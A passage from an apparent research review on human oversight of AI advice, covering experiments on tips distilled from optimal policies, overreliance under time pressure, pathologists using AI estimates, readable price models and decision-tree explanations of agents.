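The tip's effect looks larger when measured by the share of people who played optimally than by the average number of steps. In the last round, people without a tip took an average of 3.8 steps more than the optimum, and the algorithm's tip reduced that gap by 0.7 steps. The algorithm had predicted a reduction of 2.3 steps, assuming everyone would follow the tip.

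We can't split the remaining 3.1 steps into compression loss and execution loss as we could for the planning flowcharts, because a computer can't play a whole round by following the tip alone.

### Why people distrusted the best tip

The tip "Server should cook twice" contradicted what players had learned in the previous two rounds, when the server should never cook. It also seems to gain nothing over having the server cook once, because the sous-chef can cook three burgers in the 24 steps the server needs to cook two.

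The algorithm's tip helps because a sous-chef who cooks only two burgers has time to chop three and plate two. People who saw the tip often worked this out. They were more likely than the other groups to have the server chop only once, a part of the optimal policy that no tip had mentioned. They also learned to have the sous-chef plate twice, as in the copying tip.

*Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* (Lee and Sinchaisri) reports that between 24% and 48% of players followed the algorithm's tip, depending on the round, while 83% to 88% followed the players' tip. Compliance with the algorithm's tip roughly doubled over the four rounds. Optimal play requires letting the server cook twice, as the algorithm's tip advises, so everyone who found the best schedule in the last round had followed the tip. They made up about two in five of those who followed it. The others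 lost steps elsewhere.

Lee and Sinchaisri also read the comments of the 247 people who had received the algorithm's tip. Some treated it as a rule and some as a hint to use the server more. Others saw it as something to try out, or ignored it until they got stuck. Their main reasons for not using it were that it seemed counterintuitive, that they couldn't fit it into their plans, and that their first attempt went badly. Three players show how differently this could turn out:

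| What the player did | Times the server cooked, rounds 1 to 4 | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the tip, then tried it when in trouble | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 38, 38, 34, 34 |
| Tried it once and decided it was a bad tip | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 41, 38, 38, 38 |
| Followed it from the second round, without success | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 40, 41, 40, 41 |

The player who gave up after one round drew a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, since following the tip had added three steps. A tip that helps only when other decisions change too can easily fail the first time a player tries it.

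Players didn't know that an algorithm had produced the tip, so a dislike of algorithms can't explain their distrust. In a pilot study, Bastani and colleagues told some players that the tip came from an AI and found no clear difference in compliance or performance. But the pilot had only 90 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

### A popular tip that was wrong

"Server should cook once" won 28% of the earlier players' votes, and "server should never cook" came next with 24%. Neither tip fits the optimal policy. The voters had realized that the server had to help cook after the chef was gone, but they underestimated how much.

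Asking only the best players wouldn't have produced a better tip, because the same one won whether Bastani and colleagues counted the votes of the top 25%, the top 5% or the single best performer. Hospitals and control rooms often get their rules of thumb from experienced staff, but in this study people agreed on a mistake because of their experience.

High compliance with the players' tip is also misleading. People given no tip let the server cook once about as often as people who were advised to, so most of those who complied would probably have done the same anyway. This habit, which the tip encouraged, rules out perfect play.

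### A correct tip that did harm

The sous-chef plates two burgers in the optimal schedule. Yet people who received this tip needed 38.37 steps in the last round, half a step more than people with no tip. Bastani and colleagues don't report a significance test for this comparison, but chance is an unlikely explanation given the spread in their other comparisons.

In the first round without the chef, both groups needed about 38.7 steps. People without a tip then kept improving, while people with the copying tip stopped improving after the second round. The tip seems to have hurt their performance by keeping them from learning.

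On its own, the tip assigns plating to the slower worker, because the sous-chef takes two steps to plate a burger and the server takes one. It makes sense only if the server is busy cooking, and people who received the copying tip rarely discovered that the server should cook twice. Plating also comes at the end of a burger's preparation, when players can no longer change much. Bastani and colleagues add that the tip led people into unfamiliar situations without addressing cooking, the main bottleneck.

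Adding the missing half of the advice may not work. In pilot studies, the researchers tried combinations of tips, but players couldn't carry them out, even when the combinations could have been part of an optimal strategy.

The copying method picks tips much as someone who cared only about fidelity would, by looking for actions that the optimal policy takes often. Its tip accurately described that policy. The method ranked "server should cook twice" only third. The algorithm's second-ranked tip, by contrast, was "sous-chef should plate once", which contradicts the optimal policy. So a designer can't judge whether a tip will help people by whether it is true or how often it applies. People combine the AI's action with their own habits, and the combination may be worse than either policy alone.

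*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* proves that this kind of mixing can do unlimited damage, even if people rarely depart from the AI's advice. A small example shows why. Suppose a patient needs two doses of medicine. Drug A twice brings a benefit of 8, drug B twice brings 10, and B followed by A brings nothing. Doctors habitually give A. The AI recommends B twice, or a second dose of A if the patient has already had one. If doctors follow each recommendation with probability $\theta$, the expected benefit is

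$$8(1-\theta)+10\theta^2.$$

This exceeds the 8 points from the old habit only if $\theta$ is above 0.8. If doctors follow the advice half the time, the benefit falls to 6.5 points. And if B followed by A did 1,000 points of harm, even doctors who followed 99% of the recommendations would do worse than those who stuck to their habit.

A designer who expects partial compliance can therefore do better by recommending something other than the AI's best action. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* describes a case from Alibaba's warehouses, where workers often packed orders in a different box from the one the software recommended. When the company changed the recommendations that workers were likely to overrule, the workers overruled fewer of them and packing time fell by 4.5%.

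### Paying people to comply

If distrust were the main obstacle, getting more people to follow the algorithm's tip should have improved their results. Bastani and colleagues tested this with 1,496 new players in the kitchen without the chef. Everyone saw "server should cook twice", and four of the five groups got something extra:

- **Pay:** the maximum bonus in the first two rounds without the chef if the server cooked twice, however long the round took
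- **Social:** a message that most of the best players had adopted the tip, even though it might seem counterintuitive
- **Pay and social:** both of these
- **Gradual:** "server should cook once" in the first round without the chef, then "server should cook twice"

| | Change in compliance, last round | Steps saved, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +18% | 0.4 |
| Pay and social | +13% | 0.01 |
| Social | +8% | -0.2 |

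The comparison group saw only the tip. People kept following the tip after the payments stopped, but compliance rose much more clearly than performance. Only the pay group's difference of 0.4 steps is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). The gradual approach did not meaningfully raise compliance by the end, and players' comments suggest the intermediate advice confused some of them.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that compliance alone may not help, because people also have to adapt the rest of their play. The results in the other two groups fit this, but the pay result is better than it looks. If 18% means that 18 more people in every 100 followed the tip, the average saving of 0.4 steps works out to about 2.2 steps for each of those people, close to the 2.3 the algorithm had predicted. It is harder to explain why the group with both pay and the message gained nothing, though with effects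 this small, it could be noise.

In either case, compliance is a poor measure of whether a rule works. In the simulated kitchen, the tip with the highest compliance was the wrong one. A hospital that audits how often nurses follow a triage card could likewise see compliance rise without any benefit to patients.

### Counterintuitive advice for overseers

An overseer who receives a surprising rule from an AI is in a similar position to the kitchen players. People already do what seems obvious, so the rule may be valuable because it contradicts their intuition, but a mistaken rule would contradict it too.

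The kitchen players were about equally skeptical of good and bad advice. They followed the copying tip, which hurt their performance, about as often as the algorithm's tip, which improved it. Telling overseers to trust the AI more would therefore have increased compliance with both.

Practice made more of a difference. In the first round without the chef, the players' wrong tip did about as well as the algorithm's (38.26 steps compared with 38.19). The algorithm's tip did better only later, as more people tried it and adjusted their schedules. In an emergency that an overseer may face only once, a familiar rule that is slightly wrong could be just as useful as a better one that takes four attempts to master. Overseers could instead practice the counterintuitive rule in a simulator, where a bad first attempt does no harm.

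Giving the reason along with the rule might also help, for example "Server should cook twice, so that the sous-chef has time to chop and plate". None of the groups received such an explanation, so the experiments don't show how much it would help.

### Limits of the kitchen experiments

The kitchen is deterministic, so the same assignments always lead to the same result. A player who finds a 34-step schedule can repeat it exactly, and a player who tries a tip learns at once what it did. In an emergency department, a patient can do badly even when staff follow a good rule, so people would need many more cases to find out whether a surprising rule helps. The researchers also designed the game so that they could compute the best strategy. An AI running a real system may be wrong about the best strategy, and its tips would then be wrong too.

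The players were online workers who earned small bonuses, and they spent a median of 27 minutes on the version in which the chef leaves. The results for that version include only 1,011 of the 1,965 people who started it. The researchers excluded, among others, anyone who failed to finish a round within 45 steps, which may have removed the people most confused by a tip. The group given the algorithm's tip had 247 of the 1,011 people, close to a quarter, so that tip doesn't seem to have caused an unusual number of dropouts or exclusions.

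Each method produced only one tip per kitchen, so the experiments can't show how often a correct tip does harm. They tested only whether people played better, not whether they could predict the AI's next move or notice a mistake in its play. The game counted simulated steps rather than seconds and kept the tip on screen, so nobody had to remember a rule or apply it against a real clock.

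## Applying rules against the clock with AI advice on screen

The kitchen players had no time limit on each assignment, but someone overseeing an AI in an emergency may have under a minute to apply a rule, with the AI's recommendation already on the screen. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) recreated this situation in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using invented patients, a written set of rules and an AI that was often wrong.

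### A complete rule and an unreliable adviser

Participants played a doctor who treats aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own treatment plan, a sheet of about eight rules. For one alien with thirst, vomiting, bloating, migraine and brain fog, the rules that mattered were these:

- Brain fog leads to low blood pressure and to broken bones.
- Migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquilizers.
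- Broken bones, thirst and vomiting together call for vitamins.

Tranquilizers and vitamins are both allowed, but the best medicine is the one that accounts for the most observed symptoms. Tranquilizers account for four and vitamins for three, so tranquilizers earn 1 point and vitamins half a point. Any other medicine earns nothing.

The AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of patients, a second-best one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%, which gave it a score of 70%. It also gave a reason, such as "low blood pressure", that participants could check against the sheet.

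A nurse who has a triage card and an AI recommendation is in much the same position. The nurse can decide from the card alone and, if there is time, can also use it to catch the AI's mistakes. But the alien sheet is always right, whereas a rule distilled from an AI can disagree with the AI without causing harm. Participants also got new rules for every patient, so they couldn't memorize them as doctors try to do with bedside rules.

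Checking advice takes less work than finding the best answer. A participant can confirm that tranquilizers are allowed by reading two lines of the sheet, but has to go through the rest to rule out a better medicine. Someone who only checks whether the advice fits the rules will catch a wrong medicine but still accept a second-best one.

### What the timer changed

Swaroop and colleagues compared four conditions. Some participants got no AI advice, some saw the advice before deciding, and some gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the advice. The rest got a random mix of all three.

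The suggested time was 60 seconds per patient, plus 20 seconds to reconsider for people who had answered first. The timer's digits turned orange near the end and red at zero, but nobody had to stop. Another clock showed the time left in the shift.

In the first experiment, 159 people each worked four five-minute shifts, with the timer on in alternate shifts. In the second, 316 people each worked one 20-minute shift, either entirely with the timer or entirely without it. Overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted. Each cell gives the result without the timer, then with it.

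| | Score | Seconds per patient | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| No advice | 58% / 59% | 63 / 41 | – |
| Advice first | 74% / 72% | 48 / 39 | 51% / 56% |
| Own answer first | 75% / 75% | 65 / 56 | 37% / 42% |
| Mixed | 70% / 65% | 61 / 44 | 59% / 65% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| No advice | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
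| Own answer first | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Mixed | 73% / 73% | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

In the first experiment, the timer did not clearly increase overreliance on advice shown first (p = 0.13). People who had worked a timed shift kept hurrying after the timer disappeared, which made the timed and untimed conditions harder to compare. The second experiment avoided this problem, and the timer increased overreliance on advice shown first from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008).

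Since 40 of every 100 recommendations were flawed, that increase means people accepted about seven more flawed recommendations per 100 patients. The overall score hardly shows it, because following the AI is usually a good way to save time. The overreliance figure also combines wrong medicines with second-best ones, so we can't tell how many of the seven patients would have received a useless treatment.

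Under the timer, asking people for their own answer first reduced the flawed recommendations they accepted from about 24 to 18 per 100 patients. It also took 14 seconds longer per patient. In a 20-minute shift, a participant could treat about 29 patients if the advice came first, but 22 if they answered first. If patients are queuing, the delay may do more harm than the mistakes this method prevents.

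The group without advice shows how well people apply a rule by hand. The sheet defines the right answer, so there is no compression loss, and every lost point is execution loss. That loss was 34 points without the timer and 49 points with it. People under the timer therefore scored 51%, while an AI that gave the best answer three times in five scored 70%. There was no such drop under the timer in the first experiment, and the groups without advice were small, so the size of the timer's effect is uncertain. But even without the timer, people lost at least a third of the points, although everyone had passed a practice test.

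### People who overrely and people who don't

Swaroop and colleagues also split participants in half by how often they accepted flawed advice. When given advice, the half that accepted flawed advice less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice, but the other half did not beat both.

This comparison is partly circular, because accepting a flawed recommendation lowers a person's score by definition. So the researchers also sorted people by their behavior in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten. The pattern largely held, so overreliance seems to be fairly stable within a session.

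Under the timer, overreliers scored 70% on hard questions when they had to give their own answer before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw the advice first. The other half of participants did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. These results come from an exploratory analysis of the mixed condition.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, looked for a quick way to identify people who overrely on AI advice. They gave 147 people the same timed task and sometimes showed deliberately wrong advice. After two questions with wrong advice, which took about six minutes to reach, they could classify 92% of people correctly. This figure may overstate the method's accuracy, because answers to those questions apparently counted towards the overreliance rate they were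 meant to predict.

In the second half of that study, some participants always saw advice first. The overreliers among them took 26 seconds per patient and scored 3 points below the AI, while the others took 46 seconds and scored 8 points above it. Overreliers also reported less effort and less pressure, so a supervisor who looks for stressed staff could easily miss those accepting bad advice.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers hid the advice from overreliers whenever the AI was uncertain, which improved the overreliers' scores. The method assumed that the AI was uncertain exactly when it was wrong. A real AI can be confident and wrong, and an overrelier would then still see the bad advice.

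*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) reduced overreliance on AI by adding forced pauses that depended on the user's trust in it. In an emergency, these pauses would take up some of the time people need to apply the rule.

### What longer rules cost

Swaroop and colleagues adapted their aliens from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a study of which features of a rule slow people down. Lage, Chen and colleagues recruited 900 people for six experiments and analyzed the 367 who passed a practice test. Participants applied written rules to choose either meals or medicines for aliens, with no deadline. Each range below covers the results for meals and medicines.

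| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's result | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | about 6 seconds |
| Defining concepts separately instead of spelling them out where they apply | 8 to 13 seconds |
| Repeating a condition in one more line | no clear effect |

A new concept therefore adds about as much time as five or six extra lines. Shortening a checklist by defining a new term at the top, such as "unstable patient", may make it slower to use. An earlier version of the research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found a similar delay of 5 to 8 seconds per concept. These concepts were new to everyone, though, and a doctor who has used a term for years would probably need less time. Extra lines added little time because people could skim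 for the one that applied. A checklist in which every line requires an examination would take much longer.

None of these changes clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so people coped with harder rules by taking more time. People can't do that under a deadline, which may be why participants without advice scored so much lower with the timer in the second alien experiment.

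Checking whether a recommendation fit the rules took 4 to 16 seconds longer than working one out from scratch. This may be partly because any correct answer counted when people worked one out themselves. Still, AI advice doesn't necessarily save time for someone who checks it properly. In the second alien experiment, timed participants who saw the advice first took 41 seconds per patient, only 3 seconds less than those with no advice.

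People took even longer, by 9 to 21 seconds, to answer questions about whether the answer would change if one symptom changed, and they got more of these questions wrong. Overseers need this kind of reasoning to predict how an AI will react when a patient's condition changes.

### A time budget for a rule

We can use the alien results to estimate how long a rule can be. In the second experiment, people without advice took 86 seconds per patient when unhurried and 44 seconds with the timer. If we count each of the eight lines on the sheet as one step, a careful step took about 10.8 seconds and a hurried one 5.5 seconds. At those rates, a person with a 60-second deadline can complete five careful steps or ten hurried ones.

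The experiment didn't measure mistakes at each step, so we have to infer them. Suppose every step goes right with probability $q$, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the decision. The chance that a decision with $n$ steps is right is then

$$P(n)=q^n.$$

If we treat the scores of 66% and 51% as the share of correct decisions after eight steps, $q$ is $0.66^{1/8}\approx 0.95$ for careful steps and $0.51^{1/8}\approx 0.92$ for hurried ones. People therefore make a mistake in about 5% of careful steps and 8% of hurried ones.

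| Steps | Careful: time | Careful: decision correct | Hurried: time | Hurried: decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 s | 86% | 17 s | 78% |
| 5 | 54 s | 77% | 28 s | 66% |
| 8 | 86 s | 66% | 44 s | 51% |
| 18 | 194 s | 39% | 99 s | 22% |

With a 60-second deadline, people could apply a five-step rule carefully and would follow it correctly 77% of the time. They would have to hurry through an eight-step rule and would follow it correctly 51% of the time. The five-step rule would lead to more correct decisions than even a perfect eight-step rule, as long as it gives the right answer in at least two thirds of cases when followed exactly. An unfamiliar term that adds 6 seconds takes slightly longer than a hurried step.

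The last row of the table has 18 steps, as many as the longest path through the power-grid tree. Operators would have time for that many, but at these error rates even a careful operator would reach the right leaf only 39% of the time. The real success rate should be higher, because reading a switch position is easier than applying a line of the alien sheet. But even with one mistake in 100 steps, an 18-step path would go wrong about one time in six.

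Some mistakes in applying a rule don't change the decision. If a checklist calls for a doctor when any warning sign is present, a nurse who overlooks one sign may still notice another and call the doctor. A small mistake in adding up a point score changes the decision only if the total is near the threshold. But a wrong answer in a decision tree sends the user down the wrong branch, and often no later step corrects it. Two rules with the same number of steps can therefore have very different execution losses.

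### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The participants who played doctors to aliens were online workers, and professionals may react differently to a clock. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

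| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored it, 1 = adopted its estimate) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments that changed to match a wrong AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

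The countdown increased reliance on the AI (p = 0.017) but not the number of correct judgments that people abandoned. When they did abandon one, their estimates were further off with the countdown, but with only 19 such cases in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

A judgment here is correct if it puts the share of tumor cells on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. By this measure the AI did not help. People changed 38 correct judgments to match wrong AI advice and 29 wrong judgments to match correct advice, although their average error fell. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the AI, because people's estimates of the same image can differ when made two weeks apart. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

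Pathologists make these estimates by eye, without a written rule, so the study doesn't show whether having one would have protected them.

Rosbach and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on time pressure as mixed, with some studies finding that people rely less on automation when time is short. Relying on it more can also improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research in which people with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did at least as well as the aid. The paper's own results suggest that this benefit is limited to searches for hard-to-find targets.

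For an overseer, the benefit would depend on the AI staying reliable. If a software fault made the AI unreliable during an emergency, the same tendency to follow its advice would lead the overseer to accept the new errors.

### Deadlines and money

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance programmers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The one-hour group used the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of labeled interactions, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group. The one-hour group also rejected the output less often (15.6% compared with 22.8%).

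The study's main aim was to validate a new measure of how much work people hand over to AI. The researchers assumed that time pressure increases reliance and checked whether their measure showed the increase. It did, but standard measures such as time spent using the AI did not clearly differ between the groups. The study is therefore weaker evidence about time pressure than it might seem.

Another study tested whether a financial penalty for mistakes makes people more careful. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants judged each review, saw advice from an AI that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. A correct answer earned 50 cents. For some reviews, participants had to answer within 30 seconds to get the money, and for others they lost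 80 cents if they were wrong.

The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. This may be because most people can barely tell these reviews apart. Someone with a usable rule might benefit more from the extra time.

The time limit slightly lowered accuracy. When the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, people with a time limit were less likely to correct their own mistakes or to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. People with the limit took about 20 seconds per review, while those without it took about 30, so most had no need to rush. Practice with a visible clock might teach overseers how much time they really have.

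Overseers may also need to admit that they can't decide in time and pass the case to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people declined to answer difficult questions much less often when they could ask an AI. In an experiment that asked 812 people about movies, offering money for correct answers did not clearly make them more willing to decline. A triage card could therefore include an instruction such as "If you can't finish this list in one minute, call a doctor."

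## Whether a readable model helps people catch its errors

The people who treated aliens checked the AI's advice against a separate sheet of rules. If an AI is simple enough, people can read the model itself, which should, in principle, help them notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices. People who could see a short formula predicted the model's output best. But when the model made a large mistake, people who could see a formula corrected it less than people who couldn't.

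### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The participants were online workers in the United States, and the apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its number of bedrooms and bathrooms, floor area and distance to the subway. The model was a linear regression, which adds a fixed amount of money for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the model or to a group with no model.

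| People in the first experiment | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses two facts (bathrooms and floor area) | 248 | 247 |
| Model uses all eight facts | 247 | 256 |
| No model | – | 252 |

The two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment, so differences between the groups come almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

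People who were given a model first practiced on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's predicted price, made their own estimate and then learned the real price. In the test, they guessed what the model would predict for a new apartment, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

Ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. The last two had one bedroom each, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both too high. The three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it has no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates for it than people with a model.

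New York prices are unusual, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten. The effect sizes in the table are approximate, converted from the reported test statistics into standard deviations.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model: short visible formula against the other three versions | Better by 0.9 | Better by 1.0 |
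| Following the model on ordinary apartments: short visible formula against long hidden one | No clear difference (p = 0.5) | No clear difference (p = 0.63) |
| Correcting the three-bathroom price: visible formulas against hidden ones | Worse by 0.2 | Worse by 0.3 |

The benefit for prediction looks much larger than the harm to error-catching, but the comparison is uneven because the last row uses only one answer per person. The first row averages each person's answers over ten apartments, which removes a lot of noise.

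For the real two-bathroom apartment, people with a visible formula and people with a hidden one did not clearly differ in how far they moved from the model's price. But those with a visible formula estimated the sale price less accurately than those with a hidden one, and people with no model were more accurate than people with a model.

On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have done better by following it more closely. But people who saw a short formula stayed no closer to the model's prices than people who used a long model whose formula was hidden. In the first experiment, those who saw the short formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this difference did not clearly reappear in the second.

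The long visible formula was the worst version for most purposes. People who saw it had more trouble predicting the model's output, strayed further from its good predictions and made larger errors on ordinary apartments. Showing people a full model, even one with only eight terms, can therefore be worse than showing them only its answer.

### Predicting a mistake without noticing it

People could understand the model better and still miss its mistake because the three-bathroom price was exactly what the formula should produce. Someone who has learned that each bathroom adds $350,000 will expect three of them to add $1.05 million, so the result won't surprise them. To see that the price is wrong, they have to think about apartments instead of the formula, and ask whether anyone would pay $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom home.

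Being able to predict a system should be more useful when a software fault makes it depart from its usual behavior. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues didn't test this, but if a corrupted model had priced a small studio at $2 million, people with the short formula would probably have noticed first.

The short formula also leaves out the number of bedrooms, which is the fact that reveals the mistake. That number was on the screen, but people working through the formula had no reason to look at it. The eight-fact formula did include bedrooms, but it added each fact's contribution separately, and a sum of that kind cannot represent a home having too many bathrooms for its bedrooms. An overseer who reads a short rule may similarly pay attention to the facts it uses and overlook those it leaves out, though the rule's mistakes are likely to involve the omitted facts.

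These conditions favored a readable model because the formula people saw was the model itself. A rule distilled from a neural network would also contain copying errors, so a reader could misjudge both what the network does and whether it is right.

### Testing the information-overload explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people failed to notice the odd apartments because the visible formulas gave them too much to take in. People didn't follow the short visible formula more closely on ordinary apartments, which counts against another possible explanation, that people trust a model more when they can see how it works.

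The third experiment, with 1,000 new people, was meant to measure how far the model moved people's opinions. Participants first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments without knowing that a model existed. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. With $u_1$ for the first estimate, $u_2$ for the revised one and $m$ for the model's price, the weight of advice is

$$W=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}.$$

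A person who first estimates $1 million, sees the model predict $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Someone who adopts the model's price has a weight of 1. Unlike the distance between the final estimate and the model's price, the weight distinguishes people who changed their minds from people who agreed with the model all along.

In the third experiment, people gave about the same weight to the short visible formula and the long hidden one. Those with visible formulas corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people had noticed the strange apartments while making their own estimates, before any formula could distract them. This fits the alien experiments, where answering first reduced overreliance under time pressure. But the third experiment also changed the practice session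 and the order of the apartments, which could also explain the improvement.

The fourth experiment tested the explanation directly. It used the setup of the first, but some participants also saw a line of text pointing out apartments with unusual combinations of features. Among participants who didn't see this text, those with a visible formula again corrected the model less than those with a hidden one. The difference practically disappeared among those who saw it.

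That is good evidence that people with a formula had overlooked something, because a reminder can close the gap only if it helps them more than everyone else. It doesn't prove that overload was the reason, since a strong warning might make everyone so suspicious of the flagged apartments that seeing the formula no longer affects their judgment. Asking people afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had would help distinguish these explanations, because overloaded people should have trouble remembering.

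For someone designing a screen for overseers, the warning about unusual cases was more useful than the formula. It worked without explaining anything about the model, but someone had to know which cases to flag.

### Reading a Pac-Man tree

The apartment model was readable from the start, but researchers have also tested whether people can use a tree distilled from an agent, a program that chooses one action after another. Qian and Zhao gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a tree distilled from a Ms. Pac-Man player. In each of four trials, participants received a game state and worked out which action the tree would choose. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on it at all) to 5 (would fully rely on it). Qian and colleagues used the same design with 50 people in 2026.

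The task requires no knowledge of Pac-Man. The tree's questions concern 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and nobody knows what the numbers mean. One of the four questions in the 2026 study gives feature 12 as 6,892.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 2 as 6,187.5. On the 2025 tree, a participant would proceed as follows:

1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173.3? Yes, so go left.
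2. Is feature 4 at most 2,304.7? Yes, so go left.
3. Is feature 2 at most 6,694.6? Yes, so the tree chooses action 7.

The tree is short, and anyone who can compare two numbers can follow it. But a person watching the game would need a computer to carry it out, because the three numbers it uses aren't visible on the screen.

Neither paper's main text gives the share of correct answers or the average trust rating. The figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because neither study describes a control group. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding of the agent, but showing an improvement would require comparing people who had the tree with people who didn't. The comparison matters because an agent can be easy to predict without a tree. One of the other Ms. Pac-Man agents in the 2026 study chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so anyone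 could have predicted it perfectly after watching a few moves.

Both studies also scored answers against the tree, so they would have marked a participant wrong for correctly predicting the agent's action in a state where the tree gives a different one.

Even if researchers scored people's predictions against the agent's actual moves, an average score could hide a drop in accuracy where the tree is wrong. Suppose people can predict half of an agent's moves without a tree, then learn to read a tree that matches the agent in 78% of states, and always believe it. Their overall accuracy rises from 50% to 78%, but in the states where the tree is wrong, it falls from 50% to zero.

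It is also not certain which tree the 50 people read. The values in their four questions fit the 2025 tree, while the example in the 2026 paper uses features 13, 7 and 11 and much smaller numbers. The 2026 paper shows its trees cut down to three levels but reports fidelity and performance for the full trees. Even perfect scores from the participants would therefore be weak evidence about the tree that Qian and colleagues evaluated.

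The trust ratings have a similar problem, because participants never learned how often the tree was right or how often it matched the agent, so they had little basis for a rating. For oversight, people's trust should match how reliable the system is in each situation, and a single rating at the end can't measure that. The LunarLander trees would be a better subject for such a study because their questions are about speed and tilt. A person can see a lander falling too fast and judge whether the tree's answer makes sense.

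### A language model that describes the tree

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) scored people's predictions against the agent's real moves. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, an engineer agent cleared rubble that might hide victims, and a medic agent treated the victims. Some agents explored every room before doing anything else, while others stopped to clear rubble and help victims as they found them.

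The researchers used DAgger to distill each agent into a decision tree. To explain a move, their method gives a language model the path through the tree for the current situation and has it write a few sentences. If every question on the path is about unexplored rooms and none is about rubble, the language model can infer that the agent is exploring.

Without the path, the language model guesses at the agent's strategy. In one test, the agent, an engineer, moved in a direction that suited both exploring and clearing rubble. GPT-4 tended to attribute the move to clearing rubble and rescuing people, as most readers probably would. When the agent was actually exploring, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 18 of 20 cases with the path and in none without it. Replacing the path with examples of the agent's past moves didn't help.

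The human study had 29 participants from a university. They watched part of a mission, predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation from one of four sources, and predicted again. The table gives the odds of a correct prediction with the path-based description, relative to each alternative.

| Alternative | Odds ratio in favor of the path-based description |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 |
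| Language model's description based on examples of past moves | 14.2 |
| The path itself, put into words by a fixed template | 18.1 |
| Explanation by a human expert | No clear difference |

An odds ratio of 4 would raise people's accuracy from 40% to 73%, for example, rather than quadruple it. People always made their prediction without an explanation first, so they might have improved simply because they had a second try. But the second try can't be the whole reason, because people who read the other machine-made explanations also had one and did much worse.

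If all three ratios come from the same regression, they also imply that the two less successful explanations cut people's odds of predicting the agent correctly to about a quarter of what they were with no explanation. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison. The result for the template would be especially important, because the template is the closest of the four to giving someone the rule itself. It lists the tree's conditions correctly, but people apparently couldn't work out from them what the agent was trying to do.

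A path is also limited because it covers only the current decision. When an agent was about to finish a task, GPT-4 often failed to predict its next move from the explanation. For agents that prioritized rescue, GPT-4 correctly predicted 40% of these moves, compared with 80% when the agent wasn't close to finishing.

People did not reliably prefer the explanations that helped them, as Hase and Bansal had also found. In direct comparisons, they liked the descriptions based on past moves about as much as the path-based ones, although those based on past moves led to far worse predictions. Some participants said in interviews that they liked an explanation even though they thought it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of a different agent.

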